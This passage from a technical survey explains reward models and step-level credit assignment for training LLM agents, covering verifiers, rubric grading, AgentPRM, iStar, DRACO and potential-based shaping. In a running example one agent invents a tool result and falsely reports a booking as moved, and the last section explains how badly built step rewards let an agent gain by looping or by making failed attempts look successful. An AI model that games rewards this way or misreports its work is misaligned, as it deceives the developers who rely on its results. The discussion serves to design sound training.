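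To train a model to score C above D, the developer needs labels that differ between them. Two of the three training tasks in AgentRM provide a progress rate, the share of the task that the agent completed. The household task provides only success or failure, and a reward model trained on that task alone did comparatively badly. Xia and colleagues suggest that the coarser label may be the reason.

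The probability also depends on the mix of attempts in the training data. Suppose that a policy solves a certain task 90% of the time, and that the verifier finds nothing in an attempt to suggest that it is right or wrong. The attempt has a 90% chance of being right, but a verifier trained on balanced data would give it 0.5. If $\pi$ is the policy's success rate on the task, the correction is

$$\text{true odds} = \frac{V}{1-V}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

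The second factor is the same for every attempt at a given task, so it doesn't change their ranking, and picking the best attempt still works. But a filter that keeps every attempt scoring above 0.8 would keep too few attempts at easy tasks and too many at hard ones. The developer can detect this with a calibration test on fresh attempts.

### Which tokens and whose attempts to train on

Park and colleagues got better results by training on the later half of each solution's tokens than by training on all of them or on the final answer alone. The proof suggests that the early tokens add noise and little information, because right and wrong solutions often begin with the same words, and the best possible score for those words is close to 0.5. The best cutoff may be different for an agent that works through 300 turns.

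They also found that the loss didn't fall when one base model wrote the solutions and the verifier was built on another. They concluded that the two should match, but gave no figures. The rule doesn't always hold. In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a reward model on Qwen3-8B and trained it on attempts by a range of models, including the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1, to cover more kinds of mistake. Their reward model writes its judgement in words, so the problem may be specific to small verifiers with a numerical head.

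A reward model can also work on attempts by a policy that produced none of its training data. Xia and colleagues trained theirs only on attempts by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. When they used it to choose among five attempts by the 70-billion-parameter version, the average score rose from 62.4 to 74.9. For AgentGen, a weaker agent, the average rose from 38.6 to 44.4, though its score on the science experiments fell from 13.9 to 10.6.

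### Learning from comparisons

If a task has no right answer to use as a label, a developer can train on people's comparisons instead, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that attempt $y_+$ beats attempt $y_-$ depends only on the difference between their scores. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, give the standard training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -E\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_+) - r_\theta(x,y_-)\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

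Here $x$ is the task, $y_+$ is the attempt that people preferred, and $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score. If the preferred attempt scores 2 points higher than the other attempt, the model predicts an 88% chance that people prefer it, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 1 point lower, the chance is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

Comparisons are easier to collect than labels when people can rank attempts but can't agree on a scale. Most people would put C above D, but they might not agree whether C deserves 0.4 or 0.6. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *RLBFF* that people who rate answers on a five-point scale have different ideas of what separates a 3 from a 4. If a reliable check exists, though, labels are easier to collect. Comparing two long attempts also means reading both, which may take hours.

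The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same task, so adding 5 to every score for one task doesn't change the loss. Wang and colleagues point out that a score of −14.5 is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt. Such scores work for GRPO, but not for a filter that uses one threshold for all tasks.

The order of two answers can also affect the choice of a model that reads them side by side. In the RLBFF tests, a judging model called RewardAnything-8B picked the better answer 77.1% of the time when that answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. A Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem because it scores each attempt separately.

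Scores learned from preferences may also fail on unfamiliar kinds of task. Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of maths, code, translation and conversation, with a ready-made reward model as the only source of reward. Its score on GSM8K fell from 60.5 to 11.3. When they trained Qwen3-8B with each of three such reward models, its GSM8K score fell from 32.0 to zero. But in one of those runs, its score on a harder maths test rose from 19.8 to 72.6, so the zeros may come from the format of the answers and not from lost ability. Feng and colleagues also built a system in which an LLM agent chooses a scoring tool for each query. The agent can write a checking program or fetch a specialised reward model. Llama trained with this system scored 73.6 on GSM8K.

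### Explicit, implicit and prompted scorers

A developer with outcome labels still has to choose how the model will represent the score. Xia and colleagues compared three designs.

The explicit reward model learns from a search tree. Starting from a point in the task, the agent tries several next actions and finishes the task once from each. The program averages the outcomes and passes the averages back up the tree, so the value of each point is roughly the average outcome of the attempts that pass through it. It repeats the process 40 times, concentrating on promising or little-explored branches. The reward model, a language model with a numerical head, then learns to predict these values by minimising the squared error.

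The implicit reward model has no numerical head. Xia and colleagues collected 16 complete attempts at each task and trained a language model $\pi_\theta$ so that the following quantity matched the outcome:

$$r_\theta = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{attempt})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{attempt})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference copy of the model and $\beta$ is a constant. An attempt gets a high score if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model. The third scorer was an 8-billion-parameter LLM judge told to pick the best attempt.

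The first column of results below averages all nine tasks, using a policy that was not trained on them. The other columns use a policy fine-tuned on the three tasks shown.

| How the attempt is chosen | Nine tasks | Web shopping | Household chores | Science experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, no scorer | 52.7 | 61.4 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
| Best of five, explicit | 61.5 | 71.0 | 94.8 | 76.1 |
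| Best of five, implicit | 54.7 | 66.4 | 94.8 | 70.6 |
| Best of five, prompted judge | 52.1 | 60.5 | 64.9 | 62.3 |

The explicit model helped on every task but one of the nine, a set of planning puzzles where the score fell from 37.7 to 33.3. The model needed little data to be useful. Training it on 4,000 labelled points was enough for an average score of 57.6, and the average kept rising as Xia and colleagues added more. Using the same model to drop weak attempts after every step, instead of only at the end, raised the average to 63.3.

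The results for the other two designs are harder to interpret. The explicit and implicit models learned from different data, so the gap between them isn't due to the form of the score alone. The judge's score of 52.1 doesn't prove that it chose worse than chance, because the single attempt used the most probable output at each step, while the five candidates were random samples. A larger judge might do better, but the judge had to fit all the candidates into one prompt, and when Xia and colleagues gave it more candidates, the program cut off the text that didn't fit.

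### Writing a critique before the score

A score alone doesn't show what the agent should fix. Fan and colleagues therefore built Agent-RRM, a reward model that writes an analysis of the attempt, then a short critique, then a score between 0 and 1.

GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, created the training data by writing all three parts for attempts by other models. Its instructions were to look for needless or missing tool calls, badly formed arguments, unverified guesses and invented tool results, to judge only the reasoning and tool use, and never to reveal the right answer. Qwen3-8B first learned to imitate 28,000 of these judgements, then trained with GRPO on another 90,000.

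Agent-RRM's score therefore estimates how GPT-OSS-120B would rate the work, not how likely the answer is to be right. Under the prompt's criteria, B should lose marks for skipping the fare rules and D for inventing a result, while C could score well even though it failed.

Fan and colleagues tried three ways of using this output. In Reagent-C, the agent makes an attempt, reads the critique, and tries again, with no training. Reagent-R ignores the critique and adds the score to the reward from an ordinary answer check:

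$$R = R_{\text{rule}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{model}}$$

Reagent-U uses both the score and the critique during training. The agent attempts each question, reads a critique of its attempt, and then tries again. GRPO compares the rewards of all the first and second attempts as one group, so an improved second attempt gets a higher advantage than the first. After training, the agent works without critiques.

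The table gives the results on GAIA (general assistant tasks), WebWalkerQA and xbench (web research), and the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Every row uses Qwen3-8B as the agent.

| Method | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | xbench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4 | 29.0 | 9.0 | 46.7 |
| No training, with critique (Reagent-C) | 25.2 | 35.5 | 15.0 | 56.7 |
| Trained with the answer check only | 34.0 | 43.5 | 32.0 | 50.0 |
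| Answer check and score (Reagent-R) | 36.9 | 45.3 | 41.0 | 53.3 |
| Answer check, score and critique (Reagent-U) | 43.7 | 46.2 | 43.0 | 60.0 |

Some of these differences are small. With the score added, the model solved three more of the 103 GAIA tasks tested. The gain on xbench is more convincing, as is the rise from 61.6 to 72.8 on Bamboogle, whose questions each require several facts. On GSM8K, the score made almost no difference (94.5 without it and 94.1 with it). The weight didn't have to be exactly 0.3, since results on xbench and AIME were similar for weights from 0.2 to 0.4 and slightly worse at 0.5.

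It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the content of the critique. Fan and colleagues describe one case in which the content clearly helped. The agent had to find the explosive force of the 1908 Tunguska event according to *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, but guessed 5 megatons without opening the article. The critique pointed this out, and on the second try the agent opened the article and correctly answered 15 megatons.

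In another case, the agent wrongly divided a number of working hours by four. The critique mentioned only a missing print statement in the agent's code, but the second attempt corrected the division. A second attempt can therefore help even when the critique doesn't mention the mistake. Reagent-U also trains on twice as many attempts as Reagent-R, which may explain part of its advantage.

### Grading against a rubric

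A rubric is a written list of criteria, and a grader gives a separate verdict on each one. If the verdict $c_k$ is 1 when the attempt meets criterion $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Here is a possible rubric for the booking task, assuming that C honestly tells the customer about the failed payment:

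| Criterion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the fare rules | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Moved the booking | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reported the correct fee | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Made no false claims | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score with equal weights** | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| **Score if the fare rules count three times** | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

With equal weights, B, which succeeded by luck, scores higher than C, which was careful but failed. If checking the fare rules counts three times as much as anything else, C scores higher, even though none of the verdicts have changed.

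Rubric grading can therefore go wrong in two ways. A wrong verdict is a mistake about the attempt, such as accepting D's claim that the booking has moved. A wrong rubric has criteria or weights that don't match what the developer wants, so the total is misleading even if every verdict is correct. A better grader reduces wrong verdicts but can't fix a wrong rubric. Developers can find out which problem they have by asking people to recheck individual verdicts and, separately, to rank whole attempts. If people agree with the verdicts but rank the attempts differently from the rubric's totals, the rubric is wrong. Some methods also apply criteria to individual steps.

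The RLBFF project shows how to train a grader that can handle many criteria. Wang and colleagues started with feedback that people had written on pairs of answers to 40,821 prompts. A language model turned the feedback into criteria with a yes-or-no verdict, such as "code readability: no", and had to quote the words that supported each one. The researchers removed criteria that an answer met only partially, and kept the rest only if everyone who had reviewed the answer had raised a similar point. This reduced the number of criteria from about 1.2 million to 100,000.

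Three volunteers then checked 126 examples against the original feedback. A majority agreed with the extracted criterion and verdict in 88.9% of cases, though the volunteers agreed only moderately with one another (Fleiss' kappa of 0.447, where 1 is perfect agreement). This check measures how faithfully the labels reflect the feedback, not whether the feedback was right.

The grader trained on these labels scored 76.3 on JudgeBench, which tests whether a scorer prefers the correct answer. A Bradley-Terry model trained on people's preferences between the same answers scored 68.9.

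Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of the rubric. They normally gave the grader a different criterion for each category of JudgeBench question. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category instead, the grader's overall score fell from 76.3 to 70.9, and its score on coding questions fell from 81.0 to 69.1. The grader and the answers were the same, so the change of criterion caused the drop.

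The wording of a criterion can also matter. For knowledge questions, the usual criterion was "accuracy", and changing it to "accuracy of information" lowered the score from 74.0 to 70.1. For reasoning questions, the usual criterion was "ethical compliance", a strange choice, yet it scored 74.5, compared with 69.4 for "accuracy of information". Wang and colleagues may have picked some criteria because they worked well on the benchmark. If so, the experiment overstates how much a developer would lose by using a sensible but untuned rubric.

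### The cost of reasoning before scoring

Wang and colleagues built two versions of their grader. The fast one reads the conversation and the criterion, and answers with a single token. Its reward is the difference between two log-probabilities:

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, the reward is 0. At 0.9 it is 2.2, and at 0.99 it is 4.6, so a single token still produces a graded score. The slow version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its reward uses the same formula.

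The fast version takes less than 0.1 seconds per task and the slow one more than 10 seconds. The slow version scored higher on JudgeBench (81.4 versus 76.3) and on RM-Bench, another test of reward models (86.2 versus 83.6). But it scored lower on PrincipleBench (83.8 versus 91.6), which covers qualities such as clarity and lack of repetition. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models concentrate too much on correctness because their earlier training rewards it. The two versions also use different base models (a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen), so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

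Whether the delay matters depends on how long the attempts take. Scoring 16 attempts at each of 64 tasks, one after another, would take less than two minutes with the fast version and almost three hours with the slow one. Three hours is a long time if the attempts themselves take seconds, but it adds little to the hundreds of sandbox-hours that Yang and colleagues needed for one batch of command-line work. The ratio between the two scoring times should also shrink for long attempts, because both versions have to process the whole record before they produce a score.

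## Scoring the steps inside an attempt

GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same advantage, so penalising attempt C in the booking example discourages the careful fare check as well as the failed payment. Scoring each step separately is a credit assignment problem, which means working out what caused a good or bad result. The same problem arises when several agents share one result.

### Value and progress

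A step in a maths solution is usually either right or wrong, but an agent's step is harder to classify. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, give the example of an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website and then undoes the mistake with the back button. Another agent must log in before it can post a comment, so it has to leave the comment page even though that step leads away from its goal.

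Many methods therefore score a step by the chance of success. A step's value is the probability that the attempt will succeed if the current policy continues from there:

$$Q_t = P(\text{success} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is everything that happened before step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action at that step. A step's progress is the change in that probability, $Q_t - Q_{t-1}$.

Suppose the policy continues a task ten times from the point after step 2 and succeeds seven times. From the point after step 3, it succeeds only two times out of ten. Step 3 then has a value of 0.2 and a progress of $0.2 - 0.7 = -0.5$. If step 4 raises the chance of success to 0.4, its value is still low, but its progress is +0.2.

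Value and progress give the same ranking of alternative actions at the same point, because progress subtracts the same $Q_{t-1}$ from each. The rankings can differ when training compares steps at different points. For example, step 2 (0.7) scores higher than step 4 (0.4) by value, even if step 2 changed nothing and step 4 rescued the attempt.

The advantage, a more general measure of progress from reinforcement learning, is an action's value minus the average value of the actions the policy might have taken. It equals $Q_t - Q_{t-1}$ if each action can have only one result and the reward comes at the end. But if a payment system sometimes fails at random, the change in probability also reflects luck, and a sensible payment call can get a negative progress score.

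These estimates are also noisy. With ten continuations from each point, the standard error of the −0.5 is about 0.19, so the true change could be from about −0.9 to −0.1. The estimates apply only to the policy that generated the continuations. A stronger policy might recover from step 3 most of the time, so developers have to update the scores as the policy improves.

### From human labels to automatic ones

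Step scores for language models began with maths. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) trained models on people's judgements of individual steps. Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2024) labelled steps automatically using Monte Carlo estimation. In this method, a language model completes the solution several times from each step, and a program checks the final answers.

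In the version Xi and colleagues describe, a step gets the label 1 if any of its continuations succeeds, and 0 otherwise. Steps 2 and 3 in the example would both get 1, which hides the drop from seven successes to two. With 16 continuations, even a step that leaves a 5% chance of success would have more than a 50% chance of getting a 1. Labeling each step with the share of its continuations that succeed avoids this problem.

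### Averaging the outcomes of repeated attempts

Two methods share the name AgentPRM. Choudhury introduced one in February 2025, in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, and Xi and colleagues introduced the other that November.

Choudhury's method doesn't start new continuations from the middle of an attempt. The policy attempts each task many times from the beginning, and a program finds all the attempts in which the agent took the same action after the same history. The label is their average reward:

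$$\hat Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{|G(s,a)|}\sum_{\tau \in G(s,a)}\;\sum_{k \ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t} r_k$$

Here $G(s,a)$ is the set of attempts that contain action $a$ after history $s$, and $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, which is usually zero until the end. The discount $\gamma$ is at most 1, and a smaller $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. If 20 attempts open the same cupboard after the same history and 14 succeed, the label is 0.7 when $\gamma$ is 1.

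A reward model learns to predict these labels with the cross-entropy loss, which works for fractions as well as for 0 and 1. The policy is then trained to take actions that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving far from its previous version. This update uses online DPO (direct preference optimisation), which compares two responses and makes the higher-scoring one more likely relative to the other. The new policy makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

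Choudhury tested this on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has up to 30 actions to complete a household chore, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent and the reward model both used Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. On unfamiliar games, the agent's success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1% over three rounds. It reached 91.0% when the agent proposed 16 responses at every turn and took the highest-scoring one. With the same prompt and no training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 76.1% of games. Choudhury didn't compare the method with training on the final outcome alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the step scores contributed.

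It is unclear how much data the experiment used. Choudhury gives 10,000 attempts per round when describing the experiment, but 70,000 when comparing the same results with another method. The amount matters because, with a reward model trained on 10,000 attempts, the policy's success rate eventually fell while its step scores kept rising.

The method also needs the same history to recur across attempts. This happens often in a text game with short commands, but rarely in a conversation with a customer, because two attempts seldom contain exactly the same words. A step whose history appears in only one attempt gets that attempt's outcome as its label.

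Choudhury also trained the reward model on pairs of actions taken after the same history, so that it learned which action was better instead of predicting a probability. The resulting policies did about as well as those from the probability-predicting model. Choudhury suggests the comparisons might have helped more with more data, since training on pairs means discarding every history that occurred only once.

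Another variant, InversePRM, learns its scores without outcome labels, by comparing an expert's steps with the policy's own. Training raises $Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')$ for the expert's steps and lowers it for the policy's, where $s'$ is the next history and $a'$ is an action the current policy would take there. With 10,000 expert demonstrations and two rounds of training, the agent reached 86.6%. An agent that only imitated the demonstrations reached 63.4%, and the expert itself scored 91.0%.

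### Training on value and progress together

Xi and colleagues train their reward model to predict both quantities. Let $M_t$ be the model's score for step $t$ and $\hat Q_t$ the label. For each step, the loss is

$$\tfrac12\,(M_t - \hat Q_t)^2 + \beta\big[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat Q_t - \hat Q_{t-1})\big]^2,$$

where the constant $\beta$, set to 1, controls how much progress matters. Suppose that the labels for steps 2 and 3 are 0.7 and 0.2. A model that predicts 0.6 and 0.1 is off by 0.1 each time, but it gets the drop of 0.5 exactly right, so the progress term for step 3 is zero. A model that predicts 0.6 and 0.3 is also off by 0.1 each time, but it underestimates the drop, and the progress term adds 0.04.

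The labels come from temporal-difference estimation, which combines an attempt's outcome with the model's own later predictions. Let $\delta_t = M_t - M_{t-1}$ be the model's predicted progress at step $t$, with the real outcome in place of $M_t$ at the last step. If $\gamma$ is 1, the label for an earlier step works out to

$$\hat Q_t = M_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

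Xi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95. Suppose the model currently scores step 2 at 0.7 and step 3 at 0.2, and the attempt fails at step 4. Then $\delta_3$ is −0.5, $\delta_4$ is −0.2, and the label for step 2 is $0.7 - 0.475 - 0.181 = 0.04$. With $\lambda = 1$ the label would be 0, the attempt's outcome. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it would be 0.4, closer to the model's existing prediction. Lowering $\lambda$ makes the labels depend less on the luck of a single attempt, but also ties them less closely to real results.

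Temporal-difference labelling saves data because one attempt gives a label to every step. Xi and colleagues compared 16 complete attempts per task, labelled this way, with one attempt per task and 16 Monte Carlo continuations from each step. The Monte Carlo method used 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens and gave worse results. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the best of 64 attempts succeeded 72.0% of the time with Monte Carlo labels and 74.0% with temporal-difference labels. On maths problems, the figures were 65.0% and 74.7%. Part of the gap may come from the Monte Carlo labelling rule, which gave a step a 1 if any continuation from it succeeded.

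The reward models also guided a beam search, which keeps several partial attempts, tries several next actions from each, and continues only with the highest-scoring attempts. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B with eight partial attempts and eight actions from each. BabyAI is a grid world where agents follow instructions, and TextCraft is a crafting game based on Minecraft. BabyAI results are average rewards out of 100, and the other results are success rates.

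| Scorer | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt by an agent fine-tuned on expert examples) | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Step model that copies the attempt's outcome to every step | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

Each column covers only 90 to 100 tasks, so the 0.7-point difference on BabyAI means little, but the gaps on WebShop and TextCraft are large. Xi and colleagues also report that results got worse when they removed the progress term.

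Beam search requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. A simulated shop can do this, but an airline's live booking system can't undo a payment just because a different action scored higher. Choudhury's approach works in both cases because it chooses among proposed actions before carrying any of them out.

### Learning step rewards from whole attempts

A reward model can also learn step scores with no step labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, do this with a method called iStar, which applies the implicit reward that Xia and colleagues tested on whole attempts to single steps:

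$$r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the reward model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy's most recent version, and $\beta$ is a constant. A step earns a positive reward if the reward model gives it a higher probability than the policy did.

During training, the policy makes eight attempts at each task, and an outcome check or a judge separates the better attempts from the worse ones. The reward model then learns from pairs $(\tau^+, \tau^-)$, where $\tau^+$ is the better attempt. It minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, with each attempt's score equal to the sum of its step rewards:

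$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in \tau^+} r_t - \sum_{t \in \tau^-} r_t\Big)$$

If successful attempts at a shopping task usually open the product description and failed ones usually don't, the reward model can lower its loss by making that step more probable. But the loss depends only on each attempt's total, so if a useful step and a useless one always occur together, the data can't show which one deserves the credit. The reward also isn't a probability of success, so a developer can't read it as a value.

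To train the policy, Liu and colleagues add a step's advantage to its attempt's advantage:

$$A_t = A_{\text{attempt}} + \alpha A_{\text{step}}$$

Both parts measure distance from the group's average in standard deviations. If an attempt scores 1 above average but one of its steps scores 1.5 below, that step's total with $\alpha = 1$ is −0.5, so training makes the step less likely even though the attempt was good.

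iStar requires no extra attempts, but it trains a second model alongside the policy. On WebShop, the policy made 128 attempts in each of 200 training steps, or 25,600 in all. Liu and colleagues combined iStar with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others. Over three runs, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on WebShop averaged 86.5% with the combination and 77.4% with RLOO alone. On VisualSokoban, a puzzle game in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, the success rate was 91.7% with iStar and 86.3% without it.

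In single runs on WebShop, RLOO alone scored 76.6% and iStar scored 89.1%. Adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing any advantages lowered iStar's score to 81.3%, and scoring individual tokens instead of steps lowered it to 82.0%. The score also fell to 79.7% with $\alpha$ at 0.5 and to 78.1% with $\alpha$ at 2, so a developer may have to tune $\alpha$ for a new task.

Because iStar needs only a ranking of attempts, it also works without a checker. In SOTOPIA, which simulates social situations such as negotiations, GPT-4o grades each agent from 0 to 10 on how well it achieved its goal. On the hard scenarios, adding iStar to GRPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to a copy of itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points are about 2% and 7% of the original scores, not the 14% and 48% that Liu and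 colleagues report.

### Turning rubric verdicts into step credit

A judge that grades an attempt against a rubric can also name the steps behind each verdict. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, use these citations to divide an attempt's advantage among its steps. The policy makes six attempts at a task. The judge, GPT-5.4, writes criteria from the instructions, adds more after reading each attempt, and grades all six attempts against the combined list. The program then drops every criterion that all six passed, and each attempt's reward is

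$$R = \frac{\text{passes} - \text{failures}}{\text{passes} + \text{failures}}.$$

GRPO turns the reward into an advantage $A$ in the usual way. The quality $q_j$ of step $j$ is the share of passes among the criteria that cite it, and a step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the cited steps. The step's weight $w_j$ is $q_j$ if $A$ is positive and $1 - q_j$ if $A$ is negative, so praise goes to the good steps and blame to the bad ones. If step $j$ contains $n_j$ tokens and all the steps together contain $N$, each token in step $j$ gets the advantage

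$$a_j = A\,\frac{N w_j}{n_j\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose attempt C has three steps of 100 tokens each: checking the fare rules, finding the flight, and the failed payment. The judge passes the criteria that cite the first two steps and fails the one that cites the payment. If the attempt's advantage is −1, ordinary GRPO gives −1 to every token, for a total of −300. DRACO gives the first two steps a weight of 0 and the payment a weight of 1, so each payment token gets −3 and every other token gets 0, for the same total.

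A step's advantage can never have the opposite sign from its attempt's, which limits the harm a mistaken judge can do. But a bad step in a good attempt therefore gets an advantage of zero at worst, whereas iStar can discourage such a step. The median number of criteria citing a step is one, so a single verdict often decides a step's quality.

Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that agents operate by writing code. The table shows success rates on AppWorld's normal and challenge tests, and on a banking version of τ-bench that the model hadn't trained on.

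| Reward | Step credit | AppWorld normal | AppWorld challenge | τ-bench banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| AppWorld's unit tests | No | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Fixed rubric | No | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| Fixed rubric | Yes | 81.9 | 59.4 | 18.7 |
| New rubric for each task | No | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
| New rubric for each task (DRACO) | Yes | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |

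With new rubrics, step credit raised the score on the normal test by 3.2 points. With a fixed rubric, it raised that score by only 0.8 points and lowered the other two, probably because the policy soon passed almost every fixed criterion. When all of an attempt's verdicts agree, every step gets an equal share of the advantage. The verdicts all agreed in 76.4% of attempts with the fixed rubric and 48.1% with new ones.

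Each row appears to come from one training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. A run with random rewards also reached 74.0 on the normal test, so some of the improvement over the untrained model didn't depend on the quality of the reward. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that better final scores don't prove that credit reached the right steps. To check that, people would have to independently label which steps were responsible.

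The judge cost $1,607 for one run of 9,600 attempts, or about 17 cents per attempt. Using the policy as its own judge cut this to $316, and the policy scored 81.1 on the normal test. If a program already tests the result, step credit can come from that program's assertions instead of the judge's criteria, as in a method called VICT.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, write a separate rubric for each step. Their rubric model reads the history and the latest action, writes three criteria for that action, and rates the action from −1 to 1 on each. The average is the step score $s_t$. The rubric model trains alongside the policy to minimise

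$$\Big(\sum_t s_t - R\Big)^2,$$

where $R$ is 1 if the agent's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A second term keeps the wording of the criteria close to that of the original model, which might otherwise write nonsense that happened to produce convenient scores.

Making the step scores add up to the outcome doesn't determine how to divide the outcome among the steps. In a successful attempt with three steps, the scores (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give a loss of zero. The first training stage therefore matters a great deal. In that stage, GPT-4o-mini makes attempts, GPT-5.4 writes criteria and scores for every step, and the rubric model learns to imitate those criteria and scores.

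Tian and colleagues tested ARCO on three sets of questions that require several searches, using two small models as agents. ARCO had the highest share of exact answers in all six combinations of agent and question set. It led the best method that scored whole attempts by 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points, or 4 to 14 of the 500 test questions in each set. Without the written criteria, accuracy on one set fell from 42.8% to 39.8%. The rubric model's size made little difference, and a version with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as one with 4 billion. However, the agent has to call the rubric model at every step, so the added computation grows with the length of the task.

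These experiments also independently test Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM, which scored 1.6 to 10.0 points below ARCO. In five of the six combinations, it also scored below Search-R1, which trains only on whether the final answer is right, so step scores are not automatically better than a reliable outcome check. Tian and colleagues kept the AgentPRM scorer fixed while the policy changed, which may have made its scores out of date.

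### Combining step scores into one number

To choose between finished attempts, a developer has to combine each attempt's step scores. The minimum, the mean and the last score can give different rankings. In this example, the scores are values, so each one is the chance of success after that step:

| Attempt | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Minimum | Mean | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
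| E | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.575 | 0.9 |
| F | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

F ranks higher than E by the minimum or the mean, but E, which made a serious mistake and then recovered, ranks higher by the last score. If the scores are values and only the result matters, the last score is the natural choice because it already reflects the whole history. Xi and colleagues use it to pick the best of several attempts.

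The minimum step score makes more sense if each score measures whether a step was correct and one mistake invalidates the whole attempt, as in a mathematical proof. It also suits rules that the agent must never break. For example, if an agent reads another customer's records at step 2, booking the right flight at step 4 doesn't make up for it.

A drawback of the mean is that extra steps can change it. If E had three extra pointless checks at the end, each with a score of 0.9, its mean would rise to 0.71, above F's. Its minimum and last score would stay the same.

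### Why adding up step scores can reward long or circular work

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the total reward over an attempt, so using values as step rewards gives the agent a reason to prolong the attempt. Suppose a task starts with a 0.5 chance of success. One agent succeeds in four steps with values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1, for a total of 3.1. Another takes nine steps with a value of 0.6 each before failing, and earns more, with a total of 5.4.

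With progress as the reward, the successful agent earns $0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5$. The agent that wandered earns 0.1 for its first step, nothing for the next eight and −0.6 for the last, for a total of −0.5.

The negative rewards are essential. Without a penalty for steps that lower the chance of success, an agent could move back and forth between a 0.4 and a 0.6 chance and collect 0.2 on every round trip. VisualSokoban's built-in rewards prevent this. An agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and loses 1 point for pushing it off, so repeating the two moves gains nothing. It also loses 0.1 points on every step.

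Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this rule, known as potential-based shaping. The developer assigns any number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state $s$ of the task, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward for moving from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. If $\gamma$ is 1, the extra rewards over $T$ steps add up to

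$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero whenever a task ends, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This is the same for every attempt from the same starting point, so neither a loop nor a detour can earn extra reward, and the best policy remains the best. That is true even if the potentials are badly wrong, although good ones help the policy learn faster. If the potential is the chance of success, the reward for each step is its progress.

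A training program can easily break the guarantee. The reward at the end has to come from the real outcome. If the program uses the reward model's score for the last step instead, the total depends on that score, and an agent can gain by making a failed attempt look successful. Subtracting the average step reward from every step also breaks the guarantee. If the average is −0.1, subtracting it adds 0.1 to each step, so longer attempts earn more again.

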